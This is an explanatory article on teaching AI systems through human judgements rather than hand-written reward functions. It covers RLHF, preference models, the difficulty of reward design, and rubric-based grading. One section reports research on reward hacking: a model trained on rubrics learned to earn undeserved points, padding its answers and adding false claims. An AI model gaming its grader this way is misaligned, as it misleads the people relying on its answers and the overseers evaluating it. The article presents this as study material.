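# Can a human teacher correct an AI system without knowing the correct reward function?

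## What does it mean to correct a system without knowing its reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, using a numerical score for each action. The rule that produces the scores is the reward function. Board games and video games have built-in scoring rules, but tasks like folding laundry or drafting a letter don't, so researchers have turned to human judgement for these. A person watches the system act and marks its behaviour as good or bad, picks the better of two attempts, or takes over and corrects a mistake. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most prominent method of this kind, fits a statistical model to people's judgements and then trains the system to score well on that model. Developers applied it first to simulated robots and games, and later to large language models, the systems behind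 chatbots.

People can often tell good behaviour from bad without being able to state the rule that separates them, and these methods rely on that ability. How far such people can correct a machine depends on what they do not know and how much they want the machine to learn from them.

### The basic terms

Suppose a person, the teacher, wants a robot to tidy a desk. From moment to moment the robot's sensors register a situation (papers on the left, a mug near the edge, a laptop half open), and its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A reward function for the task would give every situation or action a number for how good it is. A crude one might give one point for each object that reaches its place and take away five for each object that breaks.

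The return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour. A run in which the robot safely puts away six objects has a return of 6, and one in which it puts away ten but breaks two has a return of 0. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many researchers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) do in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*.

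The teacher in this story can't give the robot a reward function, but can react to what it does. Saying "good" when the mug reaches the shelf is evaluative feedback, which rates the behaviour without specifying what the robot should have done instead. Choosing the better of two attempts is a comparison. The teacher can also grab the arm and steer it round the laptop. All of these count as correction in the broad sense, which includes any signal by which the teacher tries to change the system's behaviour.

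*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats each such signal as a choice among options that gives evidence about one underlying reward function. For example, a teacher who switches the robot off has chosen a motionless robot over whatever it was about to do. Treating every signal this way hides some differences, though. A sharp "no" may refer to the last movement, a wrong guess about the goal, a standing preference, or the limits of what the teacher wants help with. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns against treating these as interchangeable.

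Physical robots already learn this way. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a model that converts camera images and a verbal instruction into arm movements, and had it fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. People labelled each attempt with its outcome, and on some attempts an expert took remote control to fix a mistake in progress. A second network learned from the labels to predict how many steps remained before success, which let the researchers identify the actions that brought success closer than expected. The first model then trained on all the recordings, including the bad ones, with an extra input showing whether each action had done so. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the rate of completed work and roughly halved the failure rate. Physical Intelligence, the company that built the system, describes the experts' takeovers as coaching.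 The researchers did write a reward function, but it only rewarded finishing the task and finishing it soon. The people who labelled the attempts judged for themselves what counted as a properly folded shirt.

### Specifying, demonstrating and recognising

A person may be able to recognise the right behaviour without being able to specify the goal or demonstrate the behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that relies on recognition. Its example is a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to express the goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and there is no obvious way to define a clean table in terms of pixels and joint angles. A simple approximation often yields a system that earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Demonstration also fails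 when the robot has many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. The method is therefore meant for tasks "for which we can only *recognize* the desired behavior". Experiments in simulated robotics and Atari games showed that systems could be trained using people's comparisons of short video clips.

Zhang and colleagues compare this kind of teacher to a sports coach, who cannot match the athlete but whose feedback still improves the athlete's performance. A system that copies its teacher can at best match the teacher, but one that learns from the teacher's verdicts can do better, as long as those verdicts stay reliable.

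Demonstrations also don't show the teacher's reasons, and people interpret requests for them differently. In a user study in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants demonstrated a task near a laptop after reading that the robot was uncertain about its distance to the laptop. Some took this as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer than they had without the prompt. Others kept the arm as far away as they could. The standard deviation of the laptop measure rose from 0.062 in unguided demonstrations to 0.137 in prompted ones. A robot that averaged the prompted demonstrations would learn a compromise that neither group intended.

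Specifying a task, meanwhile, has become much easier for people who do not program. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected a general-purpose vision-language model, GPT Astra, to a humanoid robot with a library of movement skills. They asked the robot to gather up the coffee bags in a new kitchen and throw away the milk and juice cartons that had gone bad, and it did so without any training for that kitchen. A sentence can specify this task because the model already has a workable idea of what people usually mean by cleaning up. But the model doesn't know what is particular to one household, such as that an old juice carton is being saved for a school project, and the owner may not think to mention the carton until the robot is carrying it to the bin.

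People can also specify an outcome without being able to recognise whether it has been achieved. For example, it is easy to say "Back up my files so that I can restore them", but almost nobody can tell by looking whether this has been done.

### Four kinds of ignorance

A teacher may fail to know the correct reward function in at least four ways, and the prospects for correction differ between them.

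In the mildest case, the teacher knows what they want but can't put it into words or code. The owner of the desk recognises a tidy desk but could not write the rule. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models this case mathematically. The true reward function expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes but is too complex for anyone to codify exactly, so the system works from an approximation. The teacher's reactions can supply much of what is missing. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot that fetches coffee and an owner who calls out, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then revises the list of features the robot considers when planning. It adds the laptop, widens the entry to electronics in general and drops an irrelevant bowl. In simulated tests where the correction called for a wider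 category, another method that could only add features scored 0.59 on a scale where 1 is optimal behaviour.

The method assumes that the owner sees what the robot did, has an ideal version of the task in mind, and is right about that ideal. Each of the other kinds of ignorance makes one of these conditions false.

Suppose the robot tidies while its owner is out. The owner comes home to a clear desk and approves, whether the receipts are in a drawer or in the shredder. This teacher has good judgment, and the goal may even be easy to state, but the owner lacks the evidence to tell whether the robot met it. The same problem arises when the owner can see the work but can't understand it. If the robot has also reorganised the files on the laptop with a program that the owner cannot read, a full recording of its work does not help. More verdicts do not help either, since each rests on the same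 partial view. The teacher needs an inventory of the drawer, or a second person who can read the program.

Someone who has just started a new job may not know whether they prefer papers filed by project or by date until they have tried one arrangement for a month. They might praise an AI system's filing in the first week and complain about it in the fourth. Neither response was a mistake, so the system has to allow for preferences that change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a learner's preferences are fixed but the learner is still finding out how to act on them. If an observer knows only that the learner's average regret (the reward lost compared with the best available choice) shrinks towards zero, the observer can work out the learner's favourite action in each situation but not, in general, how the learner ranks the others. When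 the preferences themselves are still forming, the favourite action can change too.

A teacher may also be confident but wrong. Suppose the owner praises the robot for wiping the laptop screen with a window cleaner that strips the coating. The owner is mistaken about the means, because they want a working laptop and would withdraw the praise if they knew about the damage. A system that learned faithfully from the praise would learn the same mistake. To avoid this, it needs either outside knowledge or some account of how its teacher makes mistakes.

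Errors about ends are harder. If the owner shares the desk and is pleased to see a colleague's papers in the bin, no fact about paper will change the owner's mind, and anyone who calls the result wrong is appealing to a standard beyond the owner's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accepts that such standards are necessary. It proposes that a system be held to norms that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that stakeholders negotiate those norms.

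### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Value learning means inferring what people want from what they say, choose or approve. Researchers pursue it either to get the behaviour right on the tasks at hand or to understand a person's goal well enough to act on it anywhere, even in situations nobody has faced yet. Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, drew this contrast in a 2015 essay, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. A narrow learner works out that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone. An ambitious learner understands its user's preferences about the very long run well enough that it could keep pursuing them after the user's death, and in the meantime it might take steps the user would never have chosen. In the desk example, a narrow learner aims for a desk that its owner finds tidy, while an ambitious learner also aims to know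 why the owner wants order and when something else matters more.

Christiano thought narrow learning was far more tractable, but he recognised that people will eventually want machines to make much better long-term plans than they can make themselves. That goes well beyond fixing errors that people would recognise. He replied that narrow learning can achieve more than it seems to. People clearly want to stay in control of their machines and to understand their own wishes better, and a system could use all its abilities to pursue those near-term goals. It could also help people deliberate with fewer mistakes, without any view of what they should conclude. He hoped this would work, but conceded that the relation between narrow learning and the larger problem was poorly understood.

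*What is ambitious value learning?* defines the ambitious aim as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour. Such a function scores whole histories, and a machine that maximised the right one could do better for people than they could do for themselves. The essay assumes unlimited computing power and data, including data on how people would behave in simulated worlds with false memories. Even then, it leaves open whether anyone could infer the function.

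The practical successes so far have been on narrow tasks. The robot of Amin and colleagues made espresso for 13 hours straight, which is good evidence that people can teach a task by judging and correcting attempts at it, but not that a machine could learn from people what they want out of life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about RLHF, which collects judgements such as how well a robot achieves its goal or how well an answer follows instructions. They argue that these judgements are useful guides in the setting where people gave them, but do not amount to an account of what is good for the person as a whole.

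### What "correct" takes for granted

Anyone who speaks of the correct reward function assumes that there is a fact about what the teacher wants, which exists before training starts and which the system could in principle find. Christiano and colleagues (2017) state this assumption precisely. In their definition, a reward function *r* generates a person's preferences if the person prefers one stretch of behaviour to another whenever *r* assigns its steps a higher total reward. If researchers know such a function, they can score the trained system against it. Otherwise they can only watch the system and judge its behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues note that this is the situation in which their method would be useful in practice.

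The definition requires a person to prefer one option whenever the sums differ, and allows at most indifference when the sums are equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preferential gaps, in which someone neither prefers one option nor finds the two equally good, such as when choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. (In the 2017 experiments, raters could mark two clips as incomparable, and the researchers left those pairs out of the data.) Adding up rewards step by step also makes it awkward to express wishes that span time, such as keeping a promise, unless the description of each situation includes the relevant history. The choice of inputs matters too. The reward function in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* depends on outcomes alone, so a robot that reads the owner's letters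 while it tidies gets the same score as one that leaves them alone, unless someone counts the reading as part of the outcome.

The preference must also stay the same while someone measures it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, gather evidence from psychology and economics that it often does not. People express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. They favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent mortality rate. If asking partly shapes the answer, a system that asks often is helping to form the goal it is supposed to learn. However, one effect they review, in which making a choice changes what a person later prefers, occurs mostly when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. It is therefore less likely to affect an owner who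 has always hated clutter than the newcomer to the job.

The discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?* includes a defence of the assumption that a correct utility function exists. If we can rank every possible course of action, we can construct a utility function for which the best one is optimal. One commenter objected that "best" appeals to a standard that nobody can properly describe. The construction also proves less than it seems to, because such a function exists for any behaviour, sensible or not. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe in a different context, a function can always assign a value of one to a single sequence of actions. Such a function gives no guidance once circumstances change.

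In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano doubted that there is a unified "what I want" on questions such as how to balance one's own welfare against other people's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that in bounded tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are usually willing to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort, so a single number for each option can represent their preferences reasonably well. Teaching a robot to tidy a desk is similarly bounded. It requires there to be a fact about what this owner wants for this desk, whereas ambitious value learning requires one about everything the owner could ever have to choose between.

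## Can people write down the reward function they have in mind?

People can fail to write a correct reward function even for a task with a simple goal. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to write one for such a task. More than half submitted a reward function that failed to express the task.

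### A simple task that experts got wrong

The participants came from four US research universities, and most were PhD students. They had to train a simulated agent on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls between them. On each of 200 steps the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it must go back to the water. The goal is for the agent to be hungry on as few steps as possible.

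A reward function for this task consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger (hungry or fed) and thirst (thirsty or not). Participants also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and they could train an agent, watch the results and try again. The first 12 participants struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the researchers shrank it to four by four for the other 18.

Participants could have used a correct reward function that gives one point for each step on which the agent is fed and nothing otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added other rewards or penalties to guide the agent, such as points for not being thirsty. The researchers then worked out the best policy under each submitted function and checked whether it did as well on the real goal as the best policy for that goal. When the food and water were in adjacent corners,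 83% of the functions passed, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

The main cause was that most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each situation looked. One participant gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, which seemed best, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty, which seemed worst. Quenching thirst seemed to matter more than satisfying hunger, so being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3 and being fed but thirsty got −0.35. These are plausible ratings of the four situations, but the algorithm maximises their sum over time.

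Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller grid, and the agent is at the water and no longer thirsty. It can set off for the food or stay and keep drinking. Suppose also that if it sets off, it reaches the food without getting thirsty and eats for ten steps before it has to go back. The sums below leave out the occasional step where one stage changes into the next.

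| What the agent does | Steps | Reward under the participant's function | Steps fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 | 0 |
| Eats | 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| Walks back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × −1 = −9 | 0 |
| Whole trip | 28 | 3.7 | 10 |
| Stays at the water and drinks | 28 | 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 | 0 |

An agent that maximises this function stays at the water and starves. The example makes the trip look better than it is, because the agent has only a 39% chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty. Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this participant's function was indeed to drink indefinitely. Only 30% of the participants mentioned how rewards add up. One of them noted that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water, but submitted a function that gave that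 state a reward of 0.5.

Many participants also overfitted their reward functions, tuning them to one learning algorithm or its settings at the expense of others. The researchers retested every function each participant had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. They counted a final choice as overfitted if an earlier attempt did much better with at least one of the three. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One of them abandoned a function that scored about 138,000 with a common algorithm and chose one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm. In a separate simulation, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them. The ranking changed almost completely when they altered the discount factor or the learning rate.

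This was a single toy task with a one-hour limit, and more time would probably have helped. But four numbers can rarely specify the reward for a real task, and in a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward function by the same trial and error. Christiano and colleagues had more success with people's comparisons than with a hand-written reward when they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The participants on the grid also had an advantage over the owner of an untidy desk, because the researchers had told them the goal in words and they only had to translate it.

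### Leaving the translation to a language model

A language model could write the reward function instead. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested this on simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. Earlier researchers had written two reward functions for each simulation, which gave six targets. Google's Gemini 3 had to write each function as a program from a description of the task and the available measurements. In some trials it also received a description of the objectives.

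A language model with access to the true function wrote the most detailed descriptions, so they contained more than a person could be expected to supply. In one, for example, a rise of 0.01 in the share of people who were critically ill was as bad as going from no restrictions to the strictest lockdown. The researchers then ranked 500 simulated runs by the true function and by the new one. A score of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

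They also used the same descriptions in a second method. Language models first listed a few measurable features, such as the severity of the lockdown and the number of critical cases. Gemini then compared pairs of imagined outcomes using the description, and an algorithm searched for feature weights that fit those comparisons. The scores below are averages over three runs with the most detailed descriptions.

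| Target | Model writes the function | Model judges pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdowns, including the political cost of needless tightening | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Lockdowns, without that cost | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, mainly health risks | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, mainly financial cost and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

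The model wrote a perfect function when the goal was just the average speed of the vehicles. But on three of the six targets, its functions ranked the runs little better than chance or worse. A detailed description of the objectives helped little on those three. On the first insulin target, for example, the score was 0.16 with no description and 0.21 with the fullest one. This may be partly because even the fullest description for that target mentions a "non-linear transformation" of blood glucose without giving the formula, so the model had to guess the shape of the curve.

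Judging pairs worked much better on that target, even though the model had the same description. With plainer descriptions, of the kind a careful person might write, the score on that target rose from 0.27 to 0.85. But judging did worse on the first traffic target, where the plainer description led to a score of 0.27 when the model wrote the function and −0.03 when it judged pairs.

These results suggest that the gap between judging and specifying is not unique to people. But they come from only six targets and one language model, and newer models may write better functions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared rankings but did not train policies on the new functions. A language model wrote all the descriptions, so the experiment does not show whether people could have written them.

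### Why people can judge what they cannot state

To describe a goal, people have to know what their own judgements rest on. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1962 that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". He distinguished what we attend to from what we rely on while attending to it. Someone who recognises a face, for example, attends to the face but relies on the details of its features. People can describe what they attend to, but they may be unsure of what they rely on or not know it at all. If they turn their whole attention to one detail, it loses the meaning it had as part of the whole.

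A desk's owner who sees that it is tidy may rely on the gaps between objects and the angle of a stack of papers. Stating the rule is hard because the owner has to consider these features one by one, and the angle of a stack is neither tidy nor untidy in itself. A rule may still exist, and someone else might find it by studying enough of the owner's judgments.

People may also give wrong reasons for their judgements. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and sometimes don't notice that something influenced them at all. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often explain their choices by relying on general ideas about which reasons are plausible. In their best-known example, shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair furthest to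 the right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. Philosophers still dispute what follows from this. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who take the stockings example as proof that introspection is untrustworthy are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to be about.

More recent experiments have found introspection to be more accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants also described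 their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices, which suggests that they were not merely inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

People like this would have a good start on the weights of a reward function, but they were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Only 40% had used a weighted sum, while the rest had taken shortcuts such as looking at a single attribute. Even small errors in the weights can matter. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how people choose schools, found that in 16% of cases the weights participants stated implied a different choice from the weights inferred from their decisions.

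The participants in the experiment with homes and films also didn't have to identify the attributes, which is the hardest part of the job, because these were already on the screen. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers failed to name a factor that nobody had pointed out to them. A person who wants to specify a tidy desk is in the shoppers' position, and has to list the attributes that matter before weighting them.

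### Reading criteria out of people's choices

If people can't list their criteria, researchers can try to infer them from the choices people make. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for doing this with the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. A language model reads pairs of answers in which a person preferred one, and proposes principles that would explain the preference. The method merges near-duplicates, tests the resulting principles against the data, and keeps those that best reproduce people's choices as a short "constitution" in plain language.

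Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a different method on seven collections of such comparisons. They trained a small neural network to describe the difference between two answers with a few features out of a possible 32, and a language model then described each feature in words. They also estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length. On a standard measure of how well a model predicts which answer is chosen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the readable features averaged 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model that people can't interpret.

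Some raters had written down why they preferred an answer, which allowed a check on the method. In 60% of those cases, the explanation matched at least one of the features the method had found in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features that were absent from the pair. The mismatches could reflect poor introspection, but they could also arise because many of the explanations were brief and the method misses some features.

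The raters would probably not have endorsed several of the criteria. In one collection, emphasising sustainability and eco-friendly options lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with the questions. The raters were apparently rejecting irrelevant material, but a reward model could learn to give lower scores to answers that emphasise sustainability even where it is relevant. In another collection, raters disliked answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. They presumably wanted help where help was possible, and would be unlikely to have agreed to a rule against admitting doubt. Movva and colleagues inferred all this from the data without asking the raters.

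On LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots and vote for the better answer, refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, often because the other chatbot had complied with a toxic request. The voters may have wanted exactly what they voted for, though the developers would object. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) similarly found that votes from a general comparison site of this kind did little to encourage less harmful answers and did not favour politeness, whereas the other collections it studied did favour politeness.

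Once a criterion is readable, developers can act on it. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of the votes against refusals and trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and its other abilities did not get worse. The developers could correct the teachers only because they could see what a model would learn from the votes.

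### Principles and scoring rubrics

Written principles and rubrics fall between coding a reward function and judging many answers one by one. A principle is general, such as "prefer the answer that admits its limits", while a rubric is a checklist for one task, usually with points for each item. People write both in ordinary language, and a language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. People can therefore inspect and edit the standard without turning "clear" or "relevant" into code.

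But a list of principles does not determine a decision, because someone still has to settle which principle wins when, for example, one favours accuracy and another favours brevity. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters by extracting principles from three collections of comparisons and applying each list in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two procedures agreed on only 73% of the pairs. Different language models applying the same principle also agreed 73% of the time, compared with 81% for repeated runs of the same model. The lists reproduced about 65% of people's choices, where chance would give 50%. Rewriting vague principles with the help of counterexamples raised agreement between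 the two procedures to 78%, but the lists predicted people's choices only about one percentage point better.

Rubrics avoid some of this vagueness because people write them for a single task and assign the points in advance. A good rubric can help a model judge answers, but a poor one can be worse than none. *C2* (2026) tested two language models on 300 pairs of answers, and the better model identified the preferred answer 61% of the time without a rubric, 75% with a good one and 49% with a poor one. Some of the gain from good rubrics comes from how they were chosen, since the grader that sorted them into good and poor considered whether they separated the preferred answer from the other.

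Experts write poor rubrics too. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 48 expert-written rubrics from two tests of AI systems. Ten gave more points to requirements that a panel of experts judged less essential, so an answer could fail on what mattered most and still score well. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that rubrics generated from the question alone tend to focus on superficial requirements and miss what distinguishes the actual answers. A person may discover what they care about only when they compare two answers.

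The gaps are more serious when developers train a system to score well on a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model this way on thousands of medical and scientific questions. During training, a second model checked which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the share of the available points that the answer earned. If a rubric gives five points for listing the warning signs of an illness and three for explaining the treatment, an answer that does only the first gets a reward of 5/8.

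With a weak checker, the model learned to get points it did not deserve, for instance by covering only half of a two-part requirement. A stronger checker greatly reduced the problem but did not solve it. After the model was trained on medical questions with the stronger checker, three leading language models compared its new answers with its answers from before training. They chose the new answers for 86% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but the old answers for 78% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by about one point, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9.

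Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the points rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% rewarded it for being true or for leaving something out. In HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the figures are 76% and 22%. A rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer should contain far more easily than all the ways in which it could be padded, misleading or irrelevant. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and language models, not patients or doctors, judged overall quality. But the explanation fits the finding that answers grew longer and contained more false claims as training went on. Developers can add a penalty for padding, but only after someone has read the answers and noticed the problem.

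## How do a teacher's comparisons become behaviour?

A teacher who picks the better of two attempts does not give either one a score, but a reinforcement learning system needs a score for every step it takes. Practice often lasts hundreds or thousands of hours, so no teacher could supply that many scores. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind dealt with this by training a second neural network, the reward model, to predict the teacher's choices. The reward model scores all of the practice, while the teacher judges less than 1% of it.

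### The training loop

Suppose the teacher wants Hopper, a simulated robot consisting of a single jointed leg, to do a backflip. At first its policy is random, so it twitches and falls over. The software records these movements and cuts out clips of one to two seconds. The teacher watches two clips and picks the better one, declares a tie, or clicks "can't tell". Early on, both clips may show failures, and the teacher might pick the one in which the robot at least tips backwards. In the 2017 experiments, the contractors who compared clips took three to five seconds on an average pair.

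Each answer goes into a database, and a training algorithm adjusts the reward model until the clips that the teacher preferred tend to get higher total scores. The policy trains on these scores by ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely when it leads to a higher total than expected. The policy has no direct access to the teacher's answers. As the robot improves, it produces new kinds of movement, and the teacher compares clips of those. Acting, comparing and fitting the reward model all happen at the same time, so the scores change while the policy is learning from them.

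The teacher's time is scarce, so the software is designed to choose useful pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the teacher's answers, and averaged their scores. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed the teacher the ones on which the models' predictions varied most. A comparison adds little if all three models already predict the teacher's answer. The researchers called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

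Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, propose a different way of choosing pairs for language models and other large systems. They estimate the uncertainty in the final layer of a single reward model, pick a strong candidate answer, and then choose a second answer to compare it with. The second answer can be another strong candidate, which helps to identify the best answer, or one whose chance of being preferred is especially uncertain, which gives the model more information about unfamiliar options. In a test on a simple mathematical function, an equal mix of the two aims needed the fewest comparisons.

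The length of the clips matters too. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs, which takes much longer. A single frame, however, can show a robot in mid-air but not whether it is rising or falling. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more from each comparison when the clips were longer, but less from each frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which the judging time depended mainly on the length of the footage.

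They also spread the comparisons throughout training. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons were of the untrained policy's behaviour, and the rest followed at a gradually falling rate. This gave the reward model a reasonable start and still left comparisons for situations the robot reached later. Versions that used all their comparisons at the start did poorly.

### Turning choices into scores

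The reward model gives a number to each step, but the teacher only chooses between clips. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two:

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

Here P(1 ≻ 2) is the predicted probability that the teacher prefers clip 1 to clip 2. The reward model estimates a reward r̂(o, a) for each step of a clip, where o is what the system observes and a is the action it takes. R₁ is the sum of these estimates over clip 1, and R₂ is the sum over clip 2. The expression exp(R) means e to the power R, where e is about 2.718.

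Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(R₁) gives 1 / [1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))], which depends only on the gap between the totals, R₁ − R₂. When the gap is zero, the probability is one half, and it rises towards 1 as clip 1's total rises further above clip 2's. If P is the probability that the teacher prefers clip 1, the gap is ln(P / (1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

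For example, suppose a teacher repeatedly compares clips of a robot clearing a desk, and picks clip A over clip B 80% of the time and B over clip C 70% of the time. The odds of A beating B are 80 to 20, so the gap between their totals is ln 4 = 1.39. The odds of B beating C are 70 to 30, so the gap is ln(7/3) = 0.85. Adding gaps means multiplying odds, so A is ahead of C by ln(4 × 7/3) = 2.23. The model therefore predicts that the teacher would pick A over C about 90% of the time, even though the teacher never compared those two clips or gave any clip a number.

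This prediction assumes that a preference depends only on the quality of each item, and not on how the two interact. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) makes this assumption explicit for people's choices between pictures, and notes that it lets the formula give each item its own score. Real choices can break the assumption. The teacher might prefer A to B for its smoother movements and B to C because the robot clears more objects, but then choose C over A because seeing them side by side makes C's greater speed stand out. No three scores can fit all of these choices, so the model has to get at least one pair wrong.

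The scores also have no natural zero. If C scores 0, then B scores 0.85 and A scores 2.23, but adding 100 to all three leaves every prediction unchanged. A high score means only that the model predicts the teacher will prefer that clip to lower-scoring ones, so all three clips might still show a robot making a mess. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should test a reward model on comparisons not used in training and on the behaviour it leads to, instead of reading its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

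### Fitting the reward model

In practice a teacher rarely judges the same pair twice, so nobody observes that A beats B 80% of the time. The network has to pool evidence from many different clips with similar features. Its training algorithm looks for the scores that make the teacher's actual answers as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ ln P(2 ≻ 1)]

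Σ means a sum over every comparison in the database, and ln is the natural logarithm. The numbers μ₁ and μ₂ record the teacher's answer. They are 1 and 0 if the teacher chose clip 1, 0 and 1 if the teacher chose clip 2, and one half each for a tie. A comparison adds −ln 0.9 = 0.11 to the loss if the model gave the teacher's choice a 90% chance, and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 if the model gave it only a 10% chance. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal settings to lower the loss.

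A choice between clips does not show which moment decided it. If the teacher prefers a clip of 25 steps, the loss is the same whether the reward model spreads the reward evenly or gives it all to one step. The model needs other comparisons to tell these possibilities apart, such as ones that include clips in which the robot takes off but does not land. Once the model can score single steps, it can score runs of any length, so the policy can train on far longer stretches of behaviour than the teacher watched.

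Teachers also sometimes click the wrong button. Under the plain formula, if the model is nearly certain of the other answer, that one mistake can dominate the loss. With a gap of 10 between two clips, a wrong click adds about 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so the same click adds only about 3. In the three-clip example, this assumption raises the gaps to 1.61 and 0.96, because some of the apparent disagreement now counts as error, but the prediction for A against C only falls from 90% to 89%.

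Christiano and colleagues found that people gave much more consistent comparisons than scores, especially on the robot tasks. On those tasks, the researchers also tried replacing the person with a program that knew the official reward. A reward model trained on the program's comparisons did much better than one trained on the exact reward totals. They attributed this to the widely varying size of the rewards, which makes the totals hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither comparisons nor totals were consistently better.

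### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. All of these had official reward functions, which the researchers used to measure the results but hid from the learners. In the games, for example, they blanked out the on-screen score, which a reward model could otherwise have learned to read. They compared training on people's answers with training on the official reward, and with training on the answers of a simulated teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher official reward.

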